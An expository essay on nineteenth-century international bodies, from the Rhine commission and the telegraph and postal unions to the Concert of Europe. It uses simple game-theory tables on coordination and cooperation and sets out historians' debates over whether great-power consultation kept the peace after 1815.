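# International governance bodies before the twentieth century and their lessons for coordinating technology

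## International bodies before 1900 and the problems they were built for

International bodies are organisations through which states together manage matters that cross their borders. States built the first permanent ones between 1815, when the Congress of Vienna settled Europe's affairs after the Napoleonic Wars, and 1899, when governments met at The Hague to discuss the laws of war. These bodies dealt with river traffic, telegrams, letters, measures, epidemics and the slave trade. All of them had to work within sovereignty, a state's claim to final authority within its territory, under which a state can refuse outside rules it has not accepted. These early bodies now come up in debates about newer technology. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, places the search for rules on artificial intelligence in a history that includes the telegraph union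 of 1865, though she warns against simple analogies.

In 1852 France and the Grand Duchy of Baden shared a telegraph station at Strasbourg, with one clerk from each side. The French clerk copied each telegram from Paris onto a special form and handed it across the table to his colleague, who translated it into German and sent it on. This account comes from *Pre-1865 International Telegraph Agreements*, a history by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the successor of the telegraph union. ITU notes elsewhere that part of the difficulty was deliberate, because each country had its own telegraph code to keep its military and political messages secret.

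Goods and people faced similar obstacles. A treaty of 1648 declared navigation on the Rhine free but left the old tolls and cargo inspections in place. In the late eighteenth century, skippers still paid one riverside ruler after another. After 1838, passengers arriving in Constantinople by sea were subject to a health council that tried to keep cholera off the ships.

Steam and electricity made such border delays a much larger share of the journey. An hour at the frontier adds little to a letter's four days in a coach, but it may be most of the time a telegram takes. The American political scientist Paul Reinsch (1911), in *Public International Unions*, traced the first administrative agreements to differences in method on either side of a border, which held up trade that could now move quickly. Faster transport also spread disease, and submarine cables ran through waters where no state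 had jurisdiction.

Governments first tried to solve the problem with bilateral treaties. By the end of the 1840s, Prussia alone had signed fifteen telegraph treaties with other German states. Twenty states signed the telegraph convention of 1865, and separate treaties between every pair would have required 190 agreements (20 × 19 / 2). Regional conventions reduced the number of treaties needed, but according to ITU, the rules for a telegram in the years before 1865 could still depend on its route, because three overlapping conventions that differed slightly covered continental Europe.

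### Treaties, congresses, commissions, unions and courts

Three tests separate the forms that states used. Does the body meet regularly? Does it have staff? Can it bind a member that objects?

A *treaty* is a written agreement between states, not an organisation. A *convention*, as used here, is a treaty among several states that sets lasting common rules. It may create an organisation or leave each government to apply the rules itself.

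A *congress* is a meeting of delegates with full powers to settle a political situation, typically after a war. A *conference* usually deals with a narrower and less urgent subject. Reinsch thought it futile to draw a sharp line between the two words, and the postal union kept calling its ordinary meetings congresses.

A *commission* is a standing body of state delegates with one task, such as keeping a river open. An *administrative union* is a more elaborate arrangement for running a shared service. It usually has periodic conferences and a permanent office, the *bureau*, which collects and circulates information but cannot give the members orders. Some unions also had a commission to supervise the bureau.

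In a *mixed court*, judges from more than one state decide individual cases. In 1817 and 1818, Britain agreed with Portugal, Spain and the Netherlands to set up such courts to rule on ships that naval patrols had captured on suspicion of slave trading.

| Form | Meets regularly? | Has staff? | Can bind a member that objects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | No | No | No; it binds only states that accept it |
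| Congress | No; governments call it for an occasion | At most a temporary secretariat | No |
| Commission | Yes | Often | Sometimes, by majority vote within its task |
| Administrative union | Yes, usually every few years | Yes, a bureau | Seldom, and mainly on lesser rules |
| Mixed court | Sits as cases arrive | Yes, judges and clerks | Yes, in the case before it |

The last column needs some care, because every state under a mixed court or a voting commission had first agreed to the treaty behind it. Such a body could override a government's later objection to a particular result. Giving a joint body this power to make or apply decisions is called *delegation*, and governments did it sparingly. Reinsch observed that they readily accepted offices that passed on information but became wary once an office could issue decisions they had to respect.

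### From Westphalia to The Hague

Histories of international order often begin with the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. The war had started in the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of hundreds of largely self-governing territories in central Europe. The Empire made peace with France at Münster and with Sweden at Osnabrück.

Both treaties contained a guarantee. The Münster text, in the English version *Treaty of Westphalia*, obliges every party to defend every article against anyone, whatever their religion. The injured party must first urge the offender not to resort to hostilities, and must take the dispute to a friendly settlement or the ordinary courts. If this fails to settle the dispute within three years, all the other parties must join the injured one "with Counsel and Force". Meanwhile, no state of the Empire may pursue its claim by arms.

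Milton, Axworthy and Simms, in *Towards a Westphalia for the Middle East*, regard this as an innovation because it made the warring parties guarantors of their own peace for the first time. According to the Library of Congress' *The Peace of Westphalia* (2017), the treaties entered the Empire's constitution in 1654 and shaped it until the Empire dissolved in 1806. Milton (2020), in *The Mutual Guarantee of the Peace of Westphalia*, traces the guarantee's effect on European diplomacy into the late eighteenth century. Yet the guarantee fails all three tests. It created no regular meeting and no staff, and it gave no joint body the job of declaring a breach, so each guarantor had to judge that for itself, with its own interests in view.

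The text of the Westphalia treaties gives little support to the popular claim that they also founded the system of sovereign states. Barth repeats a version of this claim in *International Organisations and Congresses*, finding in the treaties a principle of territorial sovereignty and a ban on outside interference. Oxford University Press' *The non-Westphalian peace* (2014) points out that neither the treaties nor the related diplomatic papers mention state sovereignty as a principle of international order. The clauses that later readers had in mind confirmed or adapted old rights of princes inside the Empire. The guarantee is also evidence against the popular claim. Duck of Minerva's *The Myth of Westphalia* notes that it made France and Sweden guarantors of the Empire's constitutional arrangements, which gave two foreign crowns a legal interest in its internal affairs.

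| Year | Event | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1648 | Peace of Westphalia | Signatories guarantee their own settlement |
| 1815 | Congress of Vienna | A commission for navigation on the Rhine |
| 1838 | Health council at Constantinople | A non-European power, the Ottoman Empire, takes part |
| 1850 | Austro-German Telegraph Union | Periodic conferences to revise technical rules |
| 1856 | Peace settlement at Paris | A commission for the Danube |
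| 1865 | International Telegraph Union | One telegraph convention for twenty states |
| 1874 | General Postal Union | A union for the international mails |
| 1875 | International Bureau of Weights and Measures | An office that keeps the standards and issues tested copies |
| 1878 | Congress of Berlin | A temporary conference secretariat |
| 1889 | Pan-American Conference opens in Washington | A plan for a tribunal among American states |
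| 1899 | First Hague Conference | 26 states negotiate on the conduct of war, and on particular weapons, with no peace to settle |

The usual starting point is 1815, mainly because the Congress of Vienna created a commission for the Rhine that year. Historians generally treat this commission, which had a continuing task, as the first genuine international organisation. The Congress itself was a single gathering, though a huge one; Barth counts 216 delegations besides those of the major powers. The great powers (Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia, joined by France in 1818) also began to consult one another at further congresses, known as the Concert of Europe. These meetings were irregular and had no secretariat, so they do not meet Barth's definition of an organisation.

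The starting date therefore depends on the definition. It could be 1648 if the test is a mutual guarantee, or 1865, which Barth treats as a second turning point, if the test is an organisation with worldwide reach. The number of bodies grew quickly after that, and by 1911 Reinsch counted more than forty-five public unions, thirty of them with a bureau or commission. His count covers only bodies that existed at the time, so it leaves out failures such as the American tribunal of 1889. Eleven states signed the plan for that tribunal, but only one ratified it.

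### Unanimity and ratification

After a delegate signed a treaty, it took effect for the state only when the government *ratified* it, or formally confirmed it, often after a parliament had approved it. The interval let the government check what its delegate had agreed to. It also let a government that had appeared supportive at the conference avoid ratifying the treaty. The negotiators at Münster allowed eight weeks for exchanging ratifications.

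Conferences normally required *unanimity*, meaning that every member had to consent to a change. This rule fully protected each member's sovereignty, but it made changes harder to pass as membership grew. Suppose each of twenty governments has a 95 per cent chance of approving a proposal, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty approve is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Real governments do not decide independently, since they bargain and copy one another, but the example shows how a reform that nearly every government favours can still fail.

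States found several ways to soften the rule without giving it up. One was to divide the text, as the Austro-German Telegraph Union did in 1857 when it put the lasting principles in a convention and the details in separate *service regulations*, which the sources call the *règlement*. Most later unions did the same. Diplomats had to be present to change a convention, but technical officials could revise the regulations. States that wanted to go further than the rest could also form a smaller union within the larger one, and according to Reinsch, these smaller unions tended to grow if the arrangement worked.

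Between the postal union's congresses, any three members could propose a change and put it to a vote. The most important provisions required unanimity, but two thirds or even a simple majority could change others. The telegraph union instead let technical questions pass unless a government objected. Howland (2014), in *An alternative mode of international order*, cites an 1872 amendment that counted an administration as agreeing if it did not answer such a question within four months.

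### Coordination: agreeing on a telegraph code

These rules of consent matter more for some problems than for others. In a *coordination problem*, every party gains from following the same rule, and no party gains if it alone abandons the rule. For example, two states, A and B, might each choose between telegraph codes X and Y, with messages passing smoothly only if the codes match. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and only their order and relative size matter.

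| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both states use the same code, whether X or Y, a state that switches alone reduces its payoff from 2 to 0. Using the same code is therefore an *equilibrium*, a combination from which no party gains by moving alone, so the agreement needs no inspectors or penalties. Each state only needs to know which code the other will use, and it can learn this from a conference or a published rule book.

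In practice each state already has a code, along with clerks who know it and equipment that suits it. Let A prefer X and B prefer Y:

| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both matching outcomes are still equilibria, so whichever code the states adopt will last. But they can argue for a long time over which one to adopt, because each state has a reason to hold out and claim that it cannot change.

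Each state is better off adopting the other's code than being unable to communicate. With these payoffs, there is also an equilibrium in which each state picks at random, choosing its own code with probability 0.6. The codes then match only 48 per cent of the time, and each state's expected payoff is 1.2, less than the 2 it would get by adopting the other's code.

Prussia and Austria faced this kind of problem in 1849, when they opened a joint telegraph station at Oderberg. They had to decide whose telegrams went first, and each would naturally prefer its own. According to the ITU, Austrian telegrams had priority on even dates and Prussian ones on odd dates. Taking turns works well for precedence, but it would be a poor way to choose a code because clerks would have to switch codes every day. The side whose code is not chosen may instead want compensation or a concession on another point.

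### Cooperation: keeping a promise of restraint

A *cooperation problem* is harder because all parties gain from mutual restraint, but each gains more by defecting while the others comply. Suppose two states promise not to use a certain weapon, or not to subsidise an export. A state's payoff is 5 if it breaks the promise while the other keeps it, 3 if both keep it, 1 if both break it, and 0 if it keeps the promise while the other breaks it.

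| | B keeps the promise | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by breaking the promise whether B keeps it (5 instead of 3) or breaks it (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both break the promise and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they had agreed on. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. More talk does not solve it, because both states already understood the deal.

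Repetition can. Suppose the two states face the same choice round after round, and each counts a payoff in the next round at a fraction *w* of the same payoff now. Each keeps the promise as long as the other does, and after any breach both break it for good. A state that keeps the promise receives 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, or 3/(1 − *w*). A state that breaks it receives 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping the promise is at least as good when

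3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *w*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The numerator is what a state gains today by cheating, and the denominator is how much more it gets from cheating successfully than from mutual breach.

The weight *w* reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next round. A patient government that values next year at 0.9 of this year, but sees only an even chance that the arrangement will survive, has a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A government with that weight breaks the promise, which is why restraint is fragile when war looks close.

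The calculation also assumes that the other side notices a breach at once. If a cheater can collect 5 for two rounds before the response comes, the condition becomes *w*² ≥ 0.5, so the weight must reach about 0.71, or about 0.79 with three rounds. *Verification*, meaning any way for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement, can shorten this delay and so make restraint worthwhile for governments that care less about the future. The Westphalian guarantee had the opposite effect where an offender kept profiting from its breach, because the injured party had to spend three years on peaceful remedies before it could call for force.

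Even a high weight on future rounds does not guarantee that states will keep their promises. If each state expects the other to cheat in every round, neither gains by being the only one to keep the promise, and both may go on breaking it indefinitely. A false report of cheating can also start the punishment.

One would expect states to delegate more to a body that faces a cooperation problem than to one that only spreads a common standard. The clearest case in Reinsch comes from just after 1900, when several states agreed to stop subsidizing their sugar producers. Each had an incentive to keep paying the subsidies quietly and undersell the rest. The states set up a commission that decided by majority vote whether a country was paying subsidies. If it found that a country was, that country's sugar faced extra duties. Reinsch considered these the greatest powers yet given to an international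 body. A single case cannot prove the pattern, and he attributed the powers to the state of the sugar industry at the time, not to any theory of delegation.

### Relative gains

So far each state has cared only about its own payoff. A government that fears a rival may also care about *relative gains*, how much it gains compared with that rival, because the rival can turn wealth or technical skill into military strength. This can be expressed simply as the state valuing a deal at its own gain minus *k* times its rival's gain. The rival's gain doesn't matter if *k* is zero, but if *k* is one, the state minds that gain as much as it welcomes an equal gain for itself.

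Suppose a state and its rival each have 1, and a deal would leave the state with 2 and the rival with 4. The state gains 1 and the rival gains 3, so the state values the deal at 1 − 3*k*. It refuses if *k* is greater than one third, even though the deal would double what it has. A transfer of 1 from the rival to the state can make the deal acceptable. Both then end with 3, a gain of 2 each, so the state values the deal at 2 − 2*k*, which is positive for any *k* below one.

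Rivalry of this kind can prevent agreement even in a coordination problem. In the second telegraph table, a state that switches from mismatched codes to its rival's code gains 2, while its rival gains 3. A state whose *k* exceeds two thirds would rather keep the mismatched codes and the two clerks who relay messages at the border.

### What the models leave out

Governments contained people who wanted different things, though the tables treat each state as one person with one set of payoffs. Reinsch noticed that an industry might resist a costly labour rule at home and then, once it had lost, campaign for a treaty that put the same cost on its foreign competitors. Delegations were divided too, so the preference a state expressed could depend on whom it sent. Technical officials who had struggled with incompatible rules tended to arrive wanting a common one, while diplomats looked for threats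 to their country's freedom of action.

The tables also give every player a free choice, which many participants did not have. The Egyptian *caisse de la dette*, which Reinsch lists beside the Danube commission, let European creditors control revenues of a country that was in no position to refuse. Howland stresses that vassal states and colonies, which were not sovereign, belonged to the administrative unions, formally as equals. A powerful state can get others to agree by threatening them, which changes their payoffs, and the resulting treaty may look just like one that everybody wanted.

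Finally, nineteenth-century governments often did not know what each outcome was worth to them, as the players in a payoff table do. Two states that disagree about how a disease spreads will disagree about whether quarantine protects anyone, and neither can say what it would gain from a common rule. Reinsch expected little resistance to uniform health measures once science had positively settled that they were indispensable, but that condition is hard to meet. Where governments were unsure of a rule's effects, they sometimes tried it on a small scale first. A limited group of postal administrations accepted liability for lost registered mail, and after that trial the 1906 postal congress at Rome extended the liability to the whole union.

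## Consultation among great powers in the Concert of Europe

The Concert of Europe was the great powers' practice, begun in 1815, of consulting one another before making important changes to the map of Europe. It had no charter, staff or court, and almost no written procedure. *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today* (Lascurettes, 2017) describes it as an agreement among leading statesmen to follow and enforce certain principles in their dealings with one another on the continent. If a member ignored the others' advice, the only risk was how they might respond.

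The Concert owes its reputation to the rarity of war between great powers after 1815. Scholars still disagree about how much consultation helped prevent such wars.

### Concert, alliance, balance and collective security

According to *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics* (Humphreys, 2017), a concert aims at a common understanding of what great powers may do and what they owe one another. Unlike an alliance, which commits its members to help one another against an enemy, a concert has no fixed enemy. It does not require friendship between its members, who still compete and could still go to war with one another.

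In a balance of power, states combine to check any state that grows too strong, which requires no meetings or shared rules. Collective security requires much more, because every member must resist an attack on any other. The Concert never imposed that duty. *Territory and Commitment* (Slantchev, 2005) quotes a British memorandum of 1818, according to which other states could resent a breach of the treaties "if they shall think fit" but were not obliged to act.

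| Arrangement | Whom it restrains | What a member owes the others |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | An outside enemy | Help in the cases the treaty covers |
| Balance of power | Whichever state grows too strong | Nothing lasting |
| Collective security | Any aggressor | Resistance to every attack |
| Concert | The great powers, and smaller states that disturb them | Consultation before acting |

The Concert was more complicated than the table shows, because it grew out of a wartime alliance against France that its members kept in reserve.

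### The settlement at Vienna

Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia defeated Napoleon in 1814. In a secret article of the peace treaty that May, they reserved for themselves the right to divide the territories France gave up. Delegations from smaller states still travelled to Vienna expecting to argue their claims, and the four powers could find no acceptable way to tell them otherwise. The powers kept postponing the official opening of the Congress while the real bargaining went on informally.

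The hardest bargaining concerned Poland and Saxony. Tsar Alexander I wanted a Polish kingdom under Russian rule and already had, by his own count, 200,000 men in the Duchy of Warsaw. Prussia wanted Saxony, whose king had been slow to abandon Napoleon. Austria and Britain gave way over Poland but not over Saxony, and on 3 January 1815 they signed a secret defensive treaty with France, which they had fought the year before. Alexander had what he wanted by then and stopped backing Prussia, which had to settle for half of Saxony's territory and fewer than half of its inhabitants.

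At the Congress of Vienna, Prussia took land on the Rhine as compensation for concessions elsewhere, and Austria took Lombardy and Venetia in northern Italy. To contain France, the powers joined Belgium to Holland in a single kingdom, declared Switzerland permanently neutral and enlarged Sardinia. They kept only 38 of the more than 350 German states that had existed before Napoleon, and grouped them in a loose confederation. The Final Act of June 1815 combined these agreements in one treaty, so that a challenge to any of them concerned every signatory. The Congress also created the Rhine commission and issued a declaration against the slave trade.

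After Napoleon's brief return in 1815, the allies took some more territory from France, imposed an indemnity of 700 million francs and stationed an army of occupation there. Slantchev considers even these terms generous. The Duke of Wellington, the British commander, had argued that if France lost too much land, it would wait for a chance to take it back.

### Meetings without an organisation

On 20 November 1815 the four victors signed the Quadruple Alliance. Its sixth article provided for the sovereigns or their ministers to meet at fixed periods to consult on common interests and consider measures for the peace of Europe. The encyclopedia entry *Concert of Europe* calls the article "a slender thread on which to weave a century's diplomacy". It did not specify how the meetings would reach decisions or who would carry them out.

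The first such meeting took place at Aix-la-Chapelle (now Aachen) in 1818. The allies ended the occupation of France and admitted it to their consultations. They also renewed the Quadruple Alliance, the four powers' plan for fighting France, and told the French government in confidence that they had done so.

Sovereigns or foreign ministers attended the early congresses. Congresses became rare after 1822, and the exceptions, Paris in 1856 and Berlin in 1878, each followed a major war. Conferences took their place, attended by the ambassadors already posted to the host capital. Lascurettes lists 26 meetings of both kinds between 1814 and 1913, fewer than ten of them congresses.

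A joint meeting of the great powers, like a shared telegraph convention, replaced many bilateral exchanges. Lindley points out in *Avoiding Tragedy in Power Politics* that five states would otherwise need ten. Austria's foreign minister, Metternich, expected to achieve more in a few days with his British counterpart, Castlereagh, than in six months of correspondence.

The meetings had no formal veto. Müller (2019), in *The Concert of Europe*, explains that the members preferred consensus, but a majority could act while a power that disagreed stood aside. The members enforced decisions by sending joint diplomatic notes, staging naval demonstrations or, in extreme cases, authorising one member to send troops.

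### The London conference on Belgium

In 1830 the Belgians rose against their Dutch king, William I, and in October they proclaimed independence. The revolt broke up the kingdom that the great powers had created as a barrier against France, and four of them had reasons to intervene. France sympathised with the Belgians and might have annexed them. Prussia leaned towards the Dutch. Britain wanted to keep France out of the Low Countries. Tsar Nicholas I saw the revolt as an attack on a fellow monarch and mobilised troops.

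Before the conference had settled anything, threats held back Belgium's neighbours, France and Prussia. France warned that it would resist a Prussian intervention, and Prussia would not fight without support. Russian troops could reach Belgium only through Prussia, which refused to let them pass, and after an uprising began in Warsaw in late November, the tsar needed them more urgently there. The French government knew that annexing a large part of Belgium would mean war with the rest of Europe.

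The ambassadors of the five powers met in London and agreed to separate Belgium from the Netherlands. They also promised one another not to seek territory, exclusive influence or any isolated advantage from the arrangement. This promise addressed concerns about relative gains, since each power cared less about who ruled Belgium than about what a rival might gain.

On 9 January 1831 the conference sent an ultimatum to the Dutch king, and then one to the Belgians. The French king, Louis-Philippe, turned down a Belgian proposal to put his second son on the new throne. In July the Belgians elected Leopold of Saxe-Coburg instead.

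William rejected the terms and attacked in August. France sent an army to drive the Dutch out and explained that there had been no time to consult. The other powers approved the intervention afterwards, on condition that the French leave when they had finished. France tried to keep a small piece of territory, but dropped the demand when Britain objected and accepted the demolition of several border forts instead. The Dutch still held Antwerp in 1832, so a French army went in again, this time with a British blockade of Dutch ports. The army began its march home three days after the Dutch surrendered.

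William held out for about five more years, and a second London conference settled the remaining terms in 1838 and 1839. Belgium became independent and permanently neutral under a guarantee from all five powers.

The conference did not prevent fighting, but it kept the fighting from becoming a war between great powers. Slantchev credits the threats, since the powers that acted were those with the most at stake. Threats explain why nobody seized Belgium in 1830, but they explain less well how a French army could enter the country twice without the rest of Europe going to war in alarm. To accept the army's presence, the other governments needed to know what it had come to do and when it would leave, and the conference had given them terms to judge it by.

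### Troppau, Crimea and the wars of 1859 to 1871

The members had never agreed whether a revolution inside a state was their concern. In 1820 revolts broke out in Spain and Naples. Austria, Prussia and Russia met at Troppau and declared that a state whose government fell to a revolution that threatened its neighbours would cease to belong to the European alliance, and that they would bring it back, by force if necessary. Castlereagh refused to accept this as a general rule, but he did not object to Austria acting in Naples, which he regarded as within Austria's sphere of influence, so long as it took no territory.

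Austria invaded Naples after a further congress at Laibach in 1821. At Verona in 1822, Britain opposed a Russian-led expedition to Spain, but the congress endorsed a French one, which restored the Bourbon king's power the next year. George Canning, who succeeded Castlereagh after his death in the summer of 1822, welcomed the return of "Every nation for itself and God for us all!"

Some historians end the Concert here, although the powers settled the Belgian question eight years later without having resolved their quarrel over revolutions. Castlereagh had told his ambassadors that the dispute need not disturb cooperation on other subjects.

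The Crimean War of 1853 to 1856 did far more damage. It began with a dispute between France and Russia over who should protect Christians in the Ottoman Empire. Russian troops entered Ottoman territory in July 1853. Diplomats at Vienna drafted a compromise note, but the sultan rejected it, and according to Slantchev, Britain and France worked against the intent of the note they had helped to write. Both then went to war with Russia. Consultation failed because two of the mediators preferred a different outcome.

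The peace of 1856 barred Russia from keeping a navy in the Black Sea. Russia, which had helped to uphold the European settlement, now wanted to overturn part of it. Two crises over Schleswig, a duchy disputed between Denmark and the German states, show the difference this made. In 1848 Prussia backed a revolt there, Russia warned Prussia to stop, with British and French support, and Prussia sought an armistice. In 1864 no such warning came. A conference in London failed, and Prussia and Austria took the duchy by force.

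France fought Austria in Italy in 1859. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, and a united Germany replaced the separate German states of the Vienna settlement. During the Franco-Prussian War, Russia repudiated the Black Sea clauses, and a conference in London then cancelled them.

Müller stresses that none of these wars spread across the continent, and that the powers met most often between 1849 and 1869. The number of meetings is a poor measure of success, because governments met more when they were more afraid of war.

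### The case for the Concert, premise by premise

The claim that the Concert kept the peace needs all of the following to be true:

1. Great powers fought one another less after 1815 than before.
2. They still had disputes serious enough to cause a war.
3. They consulted about those disputes.
4. Consultation, or the rules that grew out of it, changed what governments did.
5. No other cause accounts for the peace equally well without it.

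The fall in great-power war is well supported. Using a list compiled by the political scientist Kalevi Holsti, Slantchev counts 34 European conflicts between 1715 and 1814, and great powers fought one another in 20 of them. He counts 13 in the Concert era, only one of them between great powers. That era must end before the war of 1859, so it covers at most about 44 years. At the same rate, a full century would have had about 30 conflicts, compared with 34 in the earlier period, and about two great-power wars, compared with 20. The peace was therefore mainly among the great powers, and on these figures Europe as a whole was not much more peaceful.

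The great powers had dangerous quarrels and met to discuss them, as the disputes over Saxony and Belgium show. Scholars disagree about whether consultation changed the powers' conduct and whether something else would have produced the same peace.

How successful the Concert looks also depends heavily on when it ended. If it ended in 1822, its record excludes the three peaceful decades that followed. If it lasted until 1914, as Müller holds, its record includes the Crimean War, the wars of unification and the failure to stop the First World War. Lascurettes dates its end to the middle of the century, arguing that the revolutions of 1848 removed the last of its founders and brought in leaders more answerable to publics that disliked compromise with foreign regimes. This dating is reasonable, but it makes the record look better than either of the other dates would.

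### Did shared rules change conduct?

The historian Paul Schroeder makes the strongest claim, that statesmen came out of the Napoleonic Wars with new ideas about how states should behave, including respect for law and for one another's rights and status. He cites as evidence the agreed settlements that nineteenth-century governments repeatedly reached in critical disputes, and finds no comparable achievements in the eighteenth century. Britain and Russia could have imposed their will on everyone else, but their dominance was mild compared with what had gone before.

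The political scientist Robert Jervis explains the Concert without assuming that governments had a change of heart. In his account, a long war against a state trying to dominate Europe makes governments more afraid of another war and keeps the winning allies together. Frequent meetings then make it harder to cheat unnoticed. In terms of the cooperation problem, governments come to value future rounds more and detect breaches sooner.

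Jennifer Mitzen attributes the effect to the meeting itself. According to a review of her book *Power in Concert*, governments that have taken a position in a forum expect one another to stick to it, and so feel less free to change course. She also notes that the founders, who had already redrawn the map, added a clause on consultation in November 1815 because they did not believe that new borders alone would keep the peace.

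Slantchev thinks the borders drawn at Vienna can very nearly explain the peace after 1815 on their own. He argues that the same states, wanting the same things, behaved differently because the settlement had satisfied the strong ones and surrounded the rest. In 1816 Russia had 800,000 soldiers, Britain 255,000, Austria 220,000, France 132,000 and Prussia 130,000. Russia had Poland, and Britain had its naval bases and nothing to conquer on the continent. France and Prussia might have gained from redrawing the borders, but almost any move they made would have hurt a state able to resist.

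Suppose a government would gain *g* by seizing a territory unopposed and lose *L* if other states resisted. If it puts the chance of resistance at *q*, its expected gain is (1 − *q*)*g* − *qL*, which is negative when *q* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *L*). With a gain of 2 and a loss of 8, any chance of resistance above 20 per cent is enough to deter it. A satisfied power has a *g* close to zero, so even a small chance of resistance deters it.

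If this is right, we should expect dissatisfied powers to test the others occasionally and then back down. France did so in 1840. It backed Mehemet Ali, the ruler of Egypt, against the Ottoman sultan, and the other four powers revived their old alliance and imposed terms without France. France mobilised nearly half a million men. Then Louis-Philippe, who had no intention of fighting, forced out his chief minister and accepted the result. Ten years later Prussia tried to organise a German union under its leadership and backed down when Austria mobilised.

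Institutionalism is the view that shared rules and bodies change what states do. Korina Kagan disputes it using a case that ought to support it strongly, the management of the declining Ottoman Empire between 1821 and 1841. She found plenty of ordinary power politics there, and Lindley quotes her conclusion that her findings "deprive institutionalism of its strongest case in the security area". The Greek revolt of the 1820s gives her argument some support. Britain joined Russia in seeking autonomy for Greece largely because it feared that Russia would act alone, and in 1828 Russia went to war with the Ottomans anyway.

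But Russia won that war and did not destroy the Ottoman Empire. Rendall (2006), in *Defensive realism and the Concert of Europe*, treats this as a real opportunity that a greedier state would have taken. He finds another in late 1814, when Prussia had already sided with Russia, British troops were still fighting the United States, and London had not yet committed itself to Austria and France. After studying four crises, he concludes that Russia, Prussia and especially France were restrained by fear of opposition, but that all three also restrained themselves. He attributes this self-restraint to cautious leaders and moderate regimes, so in his account neither the map of Europe nor the powers' meetings fully explains their behavior.

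Lindley tested the effect of meetings more directly by comparing the Concert's first five crises with the partition of Poland in 1772, which the powers had handled by bilateral diplomacy. In four of the five crises, meeting modestly increased what governments knew about one another's positions. That helped to end two crises peacefully and left two in a peaceful standoff. The information made the governments' threats work faster but did not make the governments more trusting. In the calculation above, a meeting gives each government a better estimate of *q*.

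Lindley says that Austria, Britain and France forced Russia and Prussia to back down at Vienna by revealing their secret alliance the day after making it. Rendall weakens this example by showing that Tsar Alexander I was already looking for a compromise before the treaty existed. Nicholas I's mistake in 1853 fits Lindley's account better. According to Slantchev, Nicholas may have believed that France would not dare to oppose him and that Austria would take his side. Yet the powers were consulting at the time, so meetings did not guarantee that a ruler would judge the others' intentions correctly.

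Two simpler explanations partly account for the powers' restraint. War exhaustion fits the first years after 1815, but Slantchev objects that other terrible wars, including the one that ended in 1648, produced no such restraint, and that memories of war fade as economies recover. British and Russian strength explains why nobody could overturn the settlement against their wishes, but not why Britain and Russia themselves left so much alone.

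It is hard to tell a satisfied power from one that follows rules, because both leave their neighbours alone. The years after 1856 should help, because Russia was no longer satisfied but the powers still consulted one another. Russia then turned against the settlement, as Slantchev's theory predicts. But Schroeder could reply that the rule against humiliating a great power no longer restrained Russia because Britain and France had already broken it. The evidence supports only the limited conclusion that consultation helped governments find terms when they already wanted to avoid war, and did little once a major power wanted something it could get only through war.

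### Who paid for the peace

The 1815 settlement did not restore the independence of Poland, Venice and Genoa, and it took much of the land of some other states. When the powers' representatives told the king of Saxony what he would lose, they made clear that they wanted his consent and not his opinion. Smaller states had little or no say in later decisions, and the powers were slow to publish the records of their meetings.

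Liberals also suffered heavily. Austrian troops ended constitutional government in Naples in 1821 and put down uprisings in Modena, Parma and the Papal States in the 1830s. Russia crushed the Polish revolt of 1830, and in 1849 it helped Austria defeat the Hungarians. By Slantchev's reasoning, this repression was partly how the system worked, because each great power left the others free to restore order in their own spheres. That removed a cause of war between them and left the rebels without a protector.

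Still, according to figures that Lascurettes takes from the political scientist Tanisha Fazal, no European state ceased to exist between 1815 and 1859. Schroeder considers this the safest time in European history to be a small state. The protection covered only existing states, so nations without one, such as the Poles, got nothing from it. It also did not apply outside Europe. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, the powers avoided a clash over Africa by agreeing on rules for claiming territory there.

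### Proposals for a global concert

In March 2021 Richard Haass and Charles Kupchan, two American foreign-policy scholars, proposed a new concert in Project Syndicate's *A Concert of Powers for a Global Era*. Its members would be China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States, which together account for roughly 70 per cent of world output and military spending. They would keep senior representatives at a permanent headquarters, and four regional organisations in Africa, the Arab world, Southeast Asia and the Americas would have delegations there. The group would consult and prepare decisions, which the United Nations and other bodies would then make and carry out.

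Haass and Kupchan want members to favour existing borders and to settle differences by persuasion, without formal rules. Each member could still act alone where it saw a vital interest. They concede that the plan would accept illiberal governments as legitimate and give up broad representation for effectiveness. They also suggest that such a group might have prevented or limited the wars in Yugoslavia, Rwanda and Syria if it had existed after the Cold War. The nineteenth-century record is little help in judging this guess, since the old Concert often let the nearest great power suppress civil conflicts.

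Lascurettes had drawn lessons for American policymakers four years earlier. He advises them to give rising powers a place that matches their strength, to value agreement for its own sake on secondary matters, and to expect compromise with rivals to hurt them politically at home. His most specific advice is to agree on loose procedures before negotiating substance. He thinks a formal veto would have let Prussia wreck the Congress of Vienna over Saxony.

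The order of events in 1815 fits poorly with that advice. The powers had already fought a war together and divided most of the territory in June before they wrote the clause on regular meetings in November. Slantchev concludes that such a system should be very rare because it needs a major war that leaves the winners free to redistribute what states value most. In 1815 that was land, but education, government and military technology now matter more, and a peace conference cannot redistribute them.

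Humphreys doubts that the Concert's particular methods offer many lessons today, because so many of them depended on the conditions of their time. The Concert's members could treat a revolt as a problem of order and set aside what the rebels wanted. Governments today would find it much harder to separate security from human rights and self-determination, and he is not sure they should try.

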